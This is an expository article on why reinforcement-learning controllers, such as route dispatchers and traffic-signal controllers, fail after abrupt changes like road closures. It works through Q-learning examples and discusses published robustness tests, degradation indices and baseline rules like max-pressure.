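# Learned reinforcement-learning controllers under abrupt change: brittleness, adaptation and the cost of retraining

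## Learned controllers and why an abrupt change defeats them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers use this method to build controllers, which repeatedly observe a process and choose an action to steer it. Learned controllers have steered balloons through the stratosphere, managed the plasma in experimental fusion reactors and matched drivers with passengers. Researchers have also proposed them for setting traffic signals and deciding where a city's ambulances should wait.

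A learned controller acts through its policy, the rule that maps what it observes to an action. The policy is usually a neural network, and it reflects the conditions it was trained under. Researchers call a difference between those conditions and the present ones a distribution shift. A shift can build up over months, as bearings wear or customers' habits drift, or happen in a minute, as when a bridge closes or a stadium empties onto the streets. After an abrupt shift, the policy still produces an action promptly at every step, with no sign of trouble, but some of those actions are now bad because the policy is out of date.

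### The decision process

Most work on the subject starts from the Markov decision process, a mathematical model with five parts. For a dispatcher, a program that picks routes for vans in a city, the state, s, is the situation it receives as input, such as the van's location, its destination, the time of day and perhaps the traffic on the main roads. The state space is the set of all such situations. An action, a, is one of the available routes, and the action space is the set of all of them. The transition function, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that the next state will be s′ when the dispatcher takes action a in state s. It reflects the road map, the traffic and the habits of other drivers, to the extent that they affect where the van ends up. The reward, r, scores each step, here as minus the number of minutes spent. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks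 later rewards, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as one received now. With γ at 0.99, a minute lost a hundred steps from now counts as much as 0.37 of a minute lost now.

In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) describe the Markov assumption as the condition that the current state and action contain everything necessary to predict the next state. They add that almost no real system fully meets it, since nobody has a sensor for the wear on every motor or for what a user is thinking.

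Training aims at the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. One common way to find it is to estimate action values. The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the total future reward that the learning program (the "agent", in the literature) can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. With correct Q-values the choice is trivial: take the action with the highest one. Q-learning, an algorithm that dates from around 1990, estimates them from experience. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-sampled Value Decay*, write its update rule as

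Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. After each step, the rule moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the quantity in the brackets, which is the reward just received plus the agent's current estimate of future reward. Because this quantity includes an estimate, an error in the value of one state passes into the values of the states that lead to it.

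An agent that always took the highest-valued action would never find out whether another action had become better. So it has to explore, which means sometimes trying actions that currently look worse. Usually, it picks an action at random with some small probability ε and takes the highest-valued one the rest of the time.

This set-up applies the same transition function and rewards to every trip. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) observe in *Position* that the model therefore encourages people to think of learning as something that ends once the agent finds an optimal policy, which the operator then runs indefinitely. A city in which roads close is a non-stationary environment, meaning that its transition function, rewards, states or actions change over time, so last week's optimal policy may be a poor one today.

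### Training first, then freezing

An untrained dispatcher's early choices would be close to random, so many developers train it in a simulator instead of on real streets. The simulator can run millions of trips, including bad ones, without making a real van late. But the resulting policy fits the simulator's city. Behdin and colleagues recount a similar problem in robotics, where policies trained purely in simulation often fail on physical machines because friction, mass and sensor delays are hard to model exactly. A road closure that nobody programmed into the simulator is a cruder mismatch of the same kind, since the agent never encounters one in training.

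Developers can also train on logs of what earlier dispatchers did in each situation and what followed. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that such logs often come from the rule-based system the learned policy is meant to replace. Operators of real systems also cannot risk many exploratory actions, so the logs tend to cover very little of the state and action spaces.

In both cases the usual practice is to stop learning at deployment. Behdin and colleagues argue against this practice, which they call "train-then-fix", and trace it through much of the field's history, from the backgammon program TD-Gammon to AlphaGo, the balloons and the fusion reactors. They concede that it suited those cases, because the rules of Go do not change and in the others the environment was easy to simulate or the deployment was brief. It suits city traffic much less well. Their main counterexample is the ride-hailing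 company Lyft, which in 2021 deployed a matching algorithm that keeps updating its value estimates from live results. They report that Lyft's staff wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and ran extensive experiments before the global launch. That difficulty probably explains much of the appeal of freezing a policy, since engineers can test it once and know that the same policy will be running tomorrow.

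### Four kinds of change

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey by Run and Ding (2026), describes a changing environment as a series of decision processes whose components are all indexed by time. The survey covers agents that adapt through their stored history while their weights stay fixed, but its classification of changes applies to any learned controller. Four of its categories cover most of the changes the dispatcher can face.

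When a road closes, the transition function changes, so the same action in the same state now leads to a different place or takes longer to reach the same one. Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, give the example of a city that positions its ambulances in anticipation of accidents and then faces unexpected congestion. Paul and Deshmukh (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest*, mention blocked warehouse paths and roads lost to natural disasters or construction. Slight changes of this sort may do little harm, and Pettet and colleagues prove a bound on how far the action values can move, but a road closure is seldom a slight change.

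Rewards change when the operator wants something different. Suppose the city decides that a minute spent on a street beside a school should count double. The map and the way the vans move stay the same, but the best route may change. Run and Ding point out that a recorded trip that was exemplary under the old rewards becomes a misleading demonstration under the new ones.

A controller's observations change when a traffic sensor fails or the city installs new sensors. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues simulated sensors that got stuck at one reading for a while and sensors that dropped out and sent a default value. Both kinds of fault cut performance significantly, even though the agents had trained with them.

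Finally, the actions change when a tunnel opens, when the city withdraws a route, or when somebody renumbers the routes.

These changes break a neural network in different ways. After a change in transitions or rewards, the network still runs because its inputs and outputs have the same form as before, but its answers are wrong. A change in observations or actions can stop it from running at all. Suppose the dispatcher's network takes in 20 travel times, feeds them to 64 internal units, and produces two outputs, one Q-value for each of two routes. The first layer multiplies the input by a 64 × 20 grid of weights. If the input grows to 21 travel times, the multiplication is undefined and the program halts with an error. Adding the new tunnel as a third route requires a third output, with 64 weights and an offset that have not been trained. If an engineer fills them with random numbers, the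 network will assign the tunnel a meaningless value, and if that value happens to be high, every van will be sent through the tunnel.

An abrupt change can also leave the number of inputs and outputs the same. If a technician swaps two sensor cables, or a clerk renumbers the routes, the network still runs, but some of its inputs or outputs no longer mean what they did during training. This is arguably worse than a crash, because people notice a crash.

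Research has concentrated on changes after which the trained network can still run. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of simulated environments for testing agents under change and tabulates eleven earlier formulations of the problem. In all eleven, the reward, the transition function or both change. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mentioned evolving state and action spaces in 2020, but only as a possible addition to their list of nine challenges.

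Keplinger and colleagues also ask how the change unfolds over time, whether the agent can detect it, and whether the agent learns the new value of whatever changed. These questions matter in practice because a dispatcher that is told of the bridge closure and the length of the detour has a far easier problem than one whose only evidence is a string of late vans.

### A closed road and a reopened one

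The harder case can be worked out by hand with a small example. Two routes lead to the same depot. Route A takes 10 minutes and route B takes 15. After long training, the agent's action values are −10 for A and −15 for B, so it takes A. Each trip is a single decision, so the update has no next-state value to add. With a learning rate of 0.1, it becomes: new value = 0.9 × old value + 0.1 × reward. Route A then closes, and a van sent that way takes 40 minutes. Later, route A reopens. The agent is not told about either change.

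| Event | Value of A | Value of B | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the closure | −10.00 | −15.00 | A |
| First trip on A after it closes (40 minutes) | −13.00 | −15.00 | A |
| Second trip on A after it closes (40 minutes) | −15.70 | −15.00 | B |
| A reopens | −15.70 | −15.00 | B |
| First exploratory trip on A (10 minutes) | −15.13 | −15.00 | B |
| Second exploratory trip on A (10 minutes) | −14.62 | −15.00 | A |

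The agent needs two trips on A to abandon it and two to return to it. The two recoveries look alike in the table, but returning takes much longer. While A is the favourite, the agent takes it on almost every trip, so the two bad trips usually come one right after the other. After the switch, the agent takes A only when it explores. If it explores on 5% of trips and chooses evenly between the two routes when it does, it takes A on one trip in 40, so it needs 80 trips on average to take A twice.

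The time lost is just as lopsided. After the closure, the agent makes two 40-minute trips where B would have taken 15 minutes each, a loss of 50 minutes. After the reopening, it makes about 78 trips on B, each 5 minutes longer than necessary, a loss of 390 minutes. Run and Ding recommend this kind of accounting, called dynamic regret, which sums over time the gap between what the agent earned and what the best policy for the conditions at each moment would have earned. A frozen policy loses time during the closure instead, because it sends every van down the closed road, at a loss of 25 minutes a trip, until somebody intervenes. When the road reopens, its route is immediately the best one again.

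An agent collects data only about the actions it takes, so it detects losses sooner than new opportunities. If its preferred action gets worse, it gets evidence the next time it takes that action, but if an action it has abandoned gets better, it gets evidence only when exploration leads it to try that action again.

The figure of 80 trips is optimistic because it assumes that the agent did not explore A during the closure. Such exploration gives accurate information at the time, but it makes the agent slower to return to A after the reopening. A single exploratory trip at 40 minutes lowers A's value to −18.13. The agent then needs five good trips on A after the reopening, which takes 200 trips in total on average. If the closure lasts long enough for A's value to fall to −40, the agent needs 18 good trips, or 720 trips in total.

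The agent takes longer to respond to a milder slowdown. If A had slowed to 16 minutes instead of 40, the agent would have needed 18 trips to switch away from it, because each trip would have changed A's estimated value so little. Each of those trips would have lost less time, though.

The same asymmetry appeared in one of the earliest applications of Q-learning to a network. In *Packet Routing in Dynamically Changing Networks* (1993), Boyan and Littman simulated a 36-node communication network in which each node learned where to forward its packets. For every destination, a node estimated the total delivery time through each of its neighbours. Each time it sent a packet, the receiving neighbour returned its own best estimate of the time remaining, and the node used this to update its estimate. When Boyan and Littman cut links during a run, the nodes adapted quickly and kept routing efficiently.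 When they raised the traffic load, the nodes soon sent packets around the new bottlenecks. But when they lowered the load again, the nodes adapted much more slowly and never returned to the shortest paths. The cause was the same as in the two-route example, because a node updated only the estimate for the neighbour it used, so an estimate that was too high might never be corrected.

Boyan and Littman explain that random exploration, the obvious remedy, worsens the congestion the nodes need to learn about, because a packet sent in a poor direction joins queues and delays every packet behind it. They instead tried having each node request estimates from all its neighbours, over a separate channel, before each decision. At low load this removed the inefficiency completely. At high load the traffic swung back and forth between two bottlenecks, and the plain algorithm, which did no exploring,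 did better. They knew of no single algorithm that performed best at every load.

A city dispatcher would face some of the same trouble, since vans sent on exploratory detours also take up road space. Even in the toy example, every exploratory trip down the closed road uses up 25 minutes.

### What slows larger systems

The reaction takes only two trips because the example is tiny. Real controllers make many decisions per journey, store their values in a neural network, and train that network on batches of recorded experience, each of which adds delay.

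The Q-learning rule passes information back one step at a time. Suppose route A consists of three stretches of road, each with its own action value, and the closure adds its 30 minutes on the last stretch. Without discounting, the first trip after the closure lowers only the value of the last stretch, by 3. The second trip also lowers the value of the middle stretch, by 0.3. Only on the third trip does the value that determines the choice between A and B fall, by 0.03. It takes 15 trips for that value to drop below −15 and the agent to switch, compared with two when the route was a single step. The delay is even longer with dozens of junctions between the decision and its consequence. Designers can shorten it by letting each update look several steps ahead, or by having the agent learn a model of the environment and practise on simulated trips, though the learned model may also be out of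 date.

Old experience causes a separate delay. Many agents store past transitions in a large replay buffer and train on random samples from it, because a network that learns only from recent experience tends to lose what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. After an abrupt change, most of the buffer describes conditions that no longer hold. For example, the dispatcher might keep its last 1,000 trips, all of them on A, and train until its value for A matches the average trip time in the buffer. That average passes 15 minutes only when more than a sixth of the buffer is new, so the dispatcher takes the closed road 167 times before it switches to B.

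Shrinking the buffer removes stale data but can also remove data the agent still needs. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, studied the problem in agents that learn a model of their environment and plan with it. The agent first learns that one goal gives a reward of 4 and another gives 2. The reward at the better goal then drops to 1, and from that point the agent trains only inside a small zone around that goal. Although the change is local, it alters the best action across most of the map, and the researchers score the agent everywhere. The agent failed to adapt with either a large or a small buffer. The large buffer, which discarded its oldest entries first, kept stale records of the reward of 4 that contaminated the model. The small buffer soon lost those records, but it also lost accurate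 records of the rest of the map because new data came only from the small zone.

Age is a poor guide to which records to discard because, as Run and Ding stress, old evidence becomes valid again when old conditions return. A dispatcher that deleted all its records of 10-minute trips on A when the road closed would have lost the correct travel time for when it reopened.

Emptying the buffer does not remove everything learned under the old conditions, because the network's weights also retain it, as Störck and colleagues note. They compared several algorithms on six small simulated tasks whose physics or rewards changed during training. In one, a car that has to rock its way up a hill gradually loses engine power. The Deep Q-Network, a standard method that combines Q-learning with a neural network and a replay buffer, failed to adapt. Proximal Policy Optimization, which learns only from data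 its current policy has just collected and so has no old transitions to contend with, earned the highest average return on three of the six tasks. But it never learned a task in which the rewards of two boxes swap sign at fixed moments, and on another task its return fell sharply late in training. Most of the changes in these tasks were gradual or came at random moments, so the comparison is weaker evidence about a single sudden break.

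Störck and colleagues suspect that the Deep Q-Network failed because of its exploration schedule. Developers commonly start training with a high ε and reduce it as the agent improves, so that it makes fewer random moves once it is competent. This is reasonable if the agent has nothing left to discover. In the two-route example, lowering ε from 5% to 0.1% lengthens the delay after the reopening from 80 trips to 4,000. At zero, the agent never goes back to A. An operator who lets ε fall to zero is therefore relying on conditions staying the same, much like one who freezes the policy, but may not realise it.

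Retraining from logs avoids experiments on live traffic, but the logs may contain no examples of the new situation. If past dispatchers nearly always took A, the records contain thousands of ordinary trips on A, very little about B, and nothing about how long A takes when it is shut. A network still outputs a value for any state and action, but for pairs absent from the data that value is an extrapolation. Because the update rule takes a maximum over actions, it tends to select extrapolations that are too high. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues cite this combination of extrapolation and maximization as the accepted explanation for why ordinary deep reinforcement learning performs poorly on fixed logs.

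Learning from logs was hard even in their own trials, which used simulated balancing and walking tasks where nothing changed. An algorithm designed for live interaction failed to learn any of the four tasks from logs, and one designed for logs reached a decent level on two. Making the logs five times as large had no significant effect, possibly because even the smallest set was big enough for that algorithm. More records of ordinary days would not help the dispatcher much either. It needs records of the closed road, and there will be none until the stale policy sends vans there.

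## Testing a controller for brittleness before deployment

An engineer can test how a learned controller handles a blocked road by blocking one in a simulator. Much of the published testing of this kind concerns traffic signals, where the controller chooses the next phase, a set of movements through a junction that can safely have a green light together. The usual score is average travel time per vehicle, so lower is better.

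The engineer chooses some disruptions, trains one copy of the controller in normal traffic and another in disrupted traffic, then freezes both and tests each in both conditions. The first copy's score in normal traffic measures the benefit of learning under ordinary conditions, and its score in disrupted traffic shows how brittle it is. The second copy's scores show whether training on disruptions improved performance in disrupted traffic and how much, if at all, it reduced performance in normal traffic.

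The engineer should test a few simple rule-based controllers on the same traffic, because a learned controller that performs worse than a simple rule is hardly worth having. The engineer should also repeat the training and the tests with different random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random number generator. The seed determines the network's initial weights, its exploratory actions and often the arrivals of simulated vehicles, so two training runs with the same settings can produce quite different controllers.

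### Choosing the disruptions

A controller can pass a mild test and still be brittle. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (Alsaqabi, 2026) describes a controller trained for one junction in Kuwait. It cut average delay by 46% compared with a fixed timetable and by 34% compared with an actuated controller, which lengthens or ends a green light when detectors register vehicles. The gains persisted when demand rose or fell by 15% and when weekend traffic replaced weekday traffic. These tests provide decent evidence about ordinary variation but almost none about how the controller would perform if one of the approaches closed.

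Testers who guess which disruptions to try may miss the most harmful ones. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) altered one part of the decision process at a time: the observations, the execution of actions, the transitions or the reward. They first calibrated two simulators so that a policy trained in one performed about equally well in the other. Then they introduced a single fault into the second, so that any further loss in performance came from the fault. All four kinds of change made policies perform worse. The most harmful fault was a delay of 20 to 60 seconds between the controller requesting a phase and the lights changing. Among the sensor faults, dead detectors did the least harm and a shortened detection range did the most.

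The largest losses tended to occur on congested networks, so it makes sense to test with rush-hour traffic. However, each of these results comes from a single run, and Al Rafi and colleagues left lane closures to future work.

### Simple rules as baselines

The simplest baseline is a fixed-time plan, which repeats the same sequence of green lights whatever the traffic. It can also become outdated, since its timings were set from old traffic counts. The greedy rule gives the green light to the phase with the most approaching vehicles. Max-pressure also accounts for the queues those vehicles would join. These last two rules compute each decision from current traffic and have no trained weights that could become outdated.

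Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, set out the max-pressure calculation. For a movement from road l to road m, let q(l, m) be the number of vehicles waiting to make it, and let r(m, p) be the share of vehicles on road m that go on to road p. The weight of the movement is

w(l, m) = q(l, m) − Σ r(m, p) q(m, p)

where the sum runs over the roads p that lead on from m. The controller multiplies each weight by the rate at which vehicles can make that movement, adds up the results for each phase, and gives the green light to the phase with the highest total.

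Suppose 12 vehicles are waiting to go north, onto a road where 10 are already queuing, and 8 are waiting to go east, onto a road where 1 is queuing. Suppose also that traffic on both of those roads can only go straight on, and that both movements clear at the same rate. The pressures are then 2 for north and 7 for east. Max-pressure serves the eastbound vehicles, while the greedy rule serves the northbound ones and sends them into a queue.

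Under idealised conditions, max-pressure provably keeps the average queue bounded at any level of demand that some signal policy could handle with capacity to spare. The proof uses the sum of the squared queue lengths. Under max-pressure, the expected change in this sum over one step is at most k − ε|X|, where |X| measures the overall size of the queues and k and ε are positive constants. The expected change is therefore negative once |X| exceeds k/ε, so long queues tend to shrink.

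The conditions for max-pressure's guarantee include unlimited room for queues and fixed shares of traffic turning each way. A blocked lane can violate both, as the queue backs up through the previous junction and drivers look for another route. The guarantee therefore does not cover the situation being tested. Max-pressure is still a useful baseline, but it may not be the best any controller could do.

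### Measuring the loss

Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, proposed a Performance Degradation Index. For a controller trained in normal traffic and tested in disrupted traffic, it is

(disrupted travel time − normal travel time) / normal travel time

An index of 0.5 means that journeys take 50% longer. But a blocked road lengthens journeys even under a perfect controller. In the earlier example of two routes to a depot, closing the 10-minute route A leaves the 15-minute route B as the best choice, so a dispatcher that switched instantly would score 0.5. A stale policy that kept sending vans on the 40-minute trip would score 3, of which only the 2.5 above that minimum is due to the policy.

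In a real network nobody knows how well a perfect controller would perform, so the engineer has to use a rule that cannot become outdated, such as the greedy rule, as the baseline instead. If travel times rise by 10% under the greedy rule and by 30% under the learned controller in the same incidents, at least some of the difference is brittleness. Comparing the absolute travel times also helps, because a controller that already performed very badly in normal traffic may not get much worse during an incident.

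### The T-REX experiments

Nguyen and colleagues built T-REX, an open-source test framework based on SUMO, a traffic simulator that models each vehicle individually. They used an artificial 4×4 grid and four road networks modelled on the German cities of Cologne and Ingolstadt, with a corridor and a region for each city. The Cologne corridor has 3 signalled junctions and the Cologne region has 8. The Ingolstadt corridor has 7 and the Ingolstadt region has 21.

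T-REX simulates an incident by placing stationary vehicles across one or more lanes of a randomly chosen road. In the city networks, busier roads have more incidents. The start time is random, and the duration comes from a distribution based on real incident records. Approaching drivers change lanes early and slow to about 8 km/h once the obstruction is within their stopping distance, which is roughly 63 metres at 50 km/h.

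Some drivers also take another route once they learn of the incident from a radio bulletin, a roadside sign, the internet or the delay itself. An informed driver diverts with probability 1/(1 + e^−V), where V = 2.5G + 2.5L − 5. G measures how far current route choices differ from the usual ones, and L is the relative saving in travel cost. If both are zero, 0.7% of informed drivers divert, and if both are 1, half do. Earlier tests of learned signal control mostly left out rerouting, although it spreads an incident's effects to distant junctions. Nguyen and colleagues had no data on how drivers learn of incidents and respond to them, so they inferred or assumed the settings.

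They compared four learning methods. The first, called the independent Q-learner here, gives every junction its own Deep Q-Network, and the junctions exchange no information. Independent PPO has the same layout but uses Proximal Policy Optimization. MPLight uses one network for all junctions, with the pressures as input. FMA2C groups the junctions into regions, each with a manager agent that sets goals for the agents at individual junctions.

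Each training episode was an hour of traffic, with two random incidents in the disrupted condition. The two Q-learning methods trained for 100 episodes and the other two for 1,400, with five seeds each. The table gives average travel times in seconds on four of the networks, first in normal traffic and then with incidents. Each learned controller was tested in the same condition it had trained in.

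| Controller | 4×4 grid | Cologne corridor | Cologne region | Ingolstadt region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 205 → 214 | 76 → 117 | 115 → 129 | 295 → 309 |
| Greedy | 145 → 161 | 135 → 158 | 85 → 93 | 302 → 334 |
| Max-pressure | 160 → 182 | 129 → 190 | 92 → 108 | 551 → 551 |
| Independent Q-learner | 146 → 192 | 92 → 150 | 86 → 102 | 243 → 263 |
| MPLight | 160 → 187 | 111 → 179 | 99 → 107 | 285 → 307 |
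| Independent PPO | 224 → 271 | 115 → 190 | 111 → 178 | 310 → 337 |
| FMA2C | 216 → 234 | 88 → 127 | 98 → 109 | 253 → 282 |

In the grid, the Q-learner and the greedy rule performed about equally in normal traffic, at 145.79 and 145.41 seconds. With incidents, the Q-learner's time rose by 46 seconds to 191.92, even though it had trained with incidents, while the greedy rule's time rose by 15 seconds to 160.78. At least 31 of the Q-learner's 46 extra seconds were therefore avoidable.

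Under incidents, a simple rule had the shortest travel time in three of these four networks. The greedy rule was fastest in the grid and the Cologne region, and the fixed-time plan was fastest in the Cologne corridor. A learned controller was fastest in the Ingolstadt region, the largest and most irregular network. If anything, the comparison in the table favors the learned controllers, because their scores are averages over their best stretch of consecutive episodes.

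Nguyen and colleagues also measured how training went. Their Learning Stability Index is the mean squared change in travel time from one episode to the next. For the Q-learner in the grid, it rose from 7 without incidents to 815 with them, or typical changes of about 3 and 29 seconds. Part of that increase does not come from learning, because random incidents would make travel times vary between episodes even under a frozen policy. Final Performance Deviation is the relative gap between the last result and the best one. The convergence rate is one divided by the number of episodes until performance settles, and is negative if the controller ends up worse than it began.

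Another measure adds up travel time over the whole of training and compares the totals with and without incidents. In the grid, incidents raised this total by 24% for the Q-learner and 11% for FMA2C. For independent PPO in the Cologne corridor, the total fell by 40%, more likely because training in normal traffic had gone badly than because incidents made learning easier. During that normal-traffic training, travel time typically jumped by about 100 seconds between episodes.

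### Incidents that the controller has never met

The most relevant test for a frozen policy is zero-shot, meaning the controller goes from normal traffic to incidents without further training. Nguyen and colleagues ran this test on three of the methods, leaving out independent PPO because it had overfitted in training. The next table gives their index for each method, along with max-pressure's own slowdown, calculated from their travel times.

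| Network | Independent Q-learner | MPLight | FMA2C | Max-pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Cologne corridor | 0.36 | 1.92 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Cologne region | 0.78 | 0.31 | 1.95 | 0.34 |
| Ingolstadt corridor | 1.54 | 0.52 | 1.09 | 0.70 |
| Ingolstadt region | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.03 |

The Q-learner has the lowest index of the three methods in the Cologne corridor and the Ingolstadt region, and MPLight has the lowest in the other three networks. Some scores look different when compared with the last column. For example, MPLight's 0.20 in the grid is not a sign of brittleness, because max-pressure slowed by the same proportion.

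Max-pressure's 0.03 in the Ingolstadt region is misleading in a different way. Trips there took nearly 600 seconds under the rule with or without incidents, about twice as long as under the fixed-time plan. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason why the rule can fail so badly. The lanes at the stop line are often short, so a long queue extends back beyond the part that the controller measures. A controller that minimises measured queues can then leave many vehicles waiting where it does not count them. For a fair comparison, max-pressure should have the same sensors as the learned controller. When Nguyen and colleagues gave it the extra upstream measurements on a 21-junction network, their new controller, which plans ahead with a learned traffic model, still cut travel time by 13% relative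 to max-pressure.

Another weakness of the published index is that it divides by the training score instead of the result of a fresh test in normal traffic. In the Cologne corridor, MPLight and the Q-learner had almost equal travel times under incidents, at 218 and 215 seconds, but the index makes MPLight look five times as brittle, at 1.92 against 0.36. MPLight's training score happened to be an excellent 75 seconds, but it took 124 seconds in a fresh test in normal traffic. When fresh tests are used for both normal traffic and incidents, the index is 0.76 for MPLight and 0.65 for the Q-learner. An engineer can catch this problem by computing the index for a controller tested in the conditions it trained in, where it should be about zero but was 0.66 for MPLight in this network.

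In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues let the agents keep learning after introducing incidents. In the grid, the Q-learner's travel time rose from about 150 seconds to nearly 400. MPLight's rose by about 60 seconds and FMA2C's by about 25, although FMA2C was much slower to begin with. The Q-learner's peak is from a five-episode average during continued training, which may explain why it is so much higher than the 235 seconds the frozen Q-learner averaged in the zero-shot test. Max-pressure took 194 seconds, less than either Q-learner figure.

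### How many runs are enough

Before deploying a controller, a city would want to know how bad the worst tenth of test runs was, as well as the average, because averages can hide the failures that matter most. In the Ingolstadt corridor, the normally trained Q-learner had an average travel time of 185 seconds under incidents, with a standard deviation of 168, compared with an average of about 73 seconds in normal traffic. Travel times cannot fall much below the normal figure, so with a spread that wide, traffic must have seized up in a minority of the runs. Max-pressure averaged 137 seconds, with a standard deviation of 43.

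Repeating a test with new incidents shows how one policy behaves, but not whether a second policy trained in the same way would do as well. Finding that out requires training again with new seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) argued for using many seeds and for reporting all settings for both the new method and the baselines. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes what can go wrong with too few seeds. Researchers ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five, and the two average learning curves could look as if they came from different algorithms.

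Five seeds is nevertheless a common choice. Alsaqabi used five, as did Nguyen and colleagues. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites an analysis by Agarwal and colleagues of a set of Atari games, in which comparing the average scores of two methods over five runs each gave a false positive more than half the time. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging. That is sensible for ranking algorithms, but it discards the worst runs, which are the ones an engineer testing for brittleness is looking for.

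It also helps to test every controller on the same incidents. Otherwise, one may look robust only because its incidents happened to be minor.

### Does training on disruptions help?

Studies disagree about whether adding disruptions to the training data makes a controller less brittle. Nguyen and colleagues found that policies trained in normal traffic often handled incidents better than policies trained with incidents. The table below gives travel times in seconds from their tests with incidents, with the normally trained policy first in each pair and the incident-trained policy second.

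| Network | Independent Q-learner | MPLight | FMA2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid | 235 / 239 | 192 / 179 | 269 / 252 |
| Cologne corridor | 215 / 260 | 218 / 248 | 248 / 198 |
| Cologne region | 153 / 146 | 129 / 224 | 292 / 224 |
| Ingolstadt corridor | 185 / 174 | 153 / 174 | 189 / 209 |
| Ingolstadt region | 285 / 453 | 515 / 556 | 366 / 334 |

Normal training did better in 8 of the 15 comparisons and incident training in 7, about what chance would produce. Incident training helped FMA2C in four of the five networks but hurt MPLight in four. These results support the claim that incident training is unreliable, but they are weaker support for the broader conclusion of Nguyen and colleagues that normally trained policies generalise better overall.

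The policy selection method may have made incident training look worse than it is. The selected policy was the one with the best ten consecutive training episodes. When incidents are random, ten episodes that happen to have minor blockages can make a mediocre policy look like the best one. In the Cologne corridor, the Q-learner trained on incidents took 135 seconds in training but 260 in the test, although both had the same kind of incident.

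Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019) had reached a much more encouraging result in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*. They trained a Q-learning controller for a single four-way junction and blocked some lanes on one approach for two hours of a four-hour simulation. A controller trained without the blockage did much worse than one trained with it, and in extreme cases its travel time almost tripled. The controller trained with the blockage had an average travel time of 258 seconds over ten runs, compared with 324 for an actuated controller and 402 for a fixed-time plan.

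These results also show how the degradation index can mislead. In normal traffic the learned controller took 202 seconds and the actuated one 300. The learned controller therefore has the higher index (0.28, against 0.08 for the actuated one), but it was still more than a minute faster with the lanes blocked.

Rodrigues and Azevedo found that training also helped controllers cope with faulty sensors, especially when combined with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one input. When sensors failed in bursts, about 16% of the time overall, a controller trained with such failures but without dropout took 315 seconds. With dropout it took 222 seconds, close to the 202 it took when every sensor worked.

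Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, varied the traffic demand instead. They simulated one junction with a realistic eight-phase signal and trained one controller on a single pattern of traffic flows, A, and another on patterns A, B and C. They compared both with a strong baseline, an actuated controller whose timings they optimised separately for each test pattern. On pattern A, both learned controllers beat the baseline, with average delays 11% to 32% lower depending on the movement. Training on three patterns therefore sacrificed little performance on familiar traffic, but it took about 1,250 episodes to settle instead of 500.

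On pattern D, which neither controller had trained on, the single-pattern controller did worse than the actuated baseline on the eastbound approach. The three-pattern controller beat the baseline on most movements and did slightly worse on two with very little traffic. Some of this improvement probably came from training on pattern B, which is more similar to D than pattern A is. On a dissimilarity measure where 0 means identical, D is 0.35 from B and 0.60 from A.

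Differences in training and testing help reconcile these results. Rodrigues and Azevedo tested their controller on the same blockage that occurred in every training run, so it only had to learn one response. In T-REX, a Q-learner trained on two random incidents per episode across a whole network and was then tested on new ones, so it had a much harder problem and, with only 100 training episodes, rather little practice.

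The disruptions also differ in how clearly they appear in the controller's observations. A change in demand alters the number of vehicles in each lane, which the controller of Kwesiga and colleagues receives as input. A T-REX controller gets no signal that a lane is blocked. A long queue may mean heavy demand, in which case a green light helps, or an obstruction ahead, in which case the green light is wasted. If the controller cannot distinguish the two situations, training it on more examples of both will produce a compromise between the two responses. The results of Al Rafi and colleagues fit this explanation, since the methods that recovered most of the lost performance tended to be those that estimated what had changed.

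A practical test should therefore include disruptions that were kept out of training altogether. Changing only the start time of a familiar blockage makes the test too easy. It is better to hold back whole roads or whole kinds of incident from training, and to report how much the test cases differ from the training cases.

### What a simulator cannot show

A bad result in simulation is a good reason to reject a controller, but simulation tests only the disruptions that somebody thought to program. Chen, Fang and Sadeh wrote in *The Real Deal* (2022) that, to their knowledge, no city had ever deployed a traffic signal controller based on reinforcement learning. The 2026 benchmark by Al Rafi and colleagues concerns the move from simulation to reality, but it uses a second simulator in place of the real world. Simple rules have a modest record on real streets. Al Asif and colleagues describe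 a field trial in which a version of max-pressure cut travel time by 4% compared with an optimised fixed-time plan, and another trial of a related method at seven junctions in India and Indonesia.

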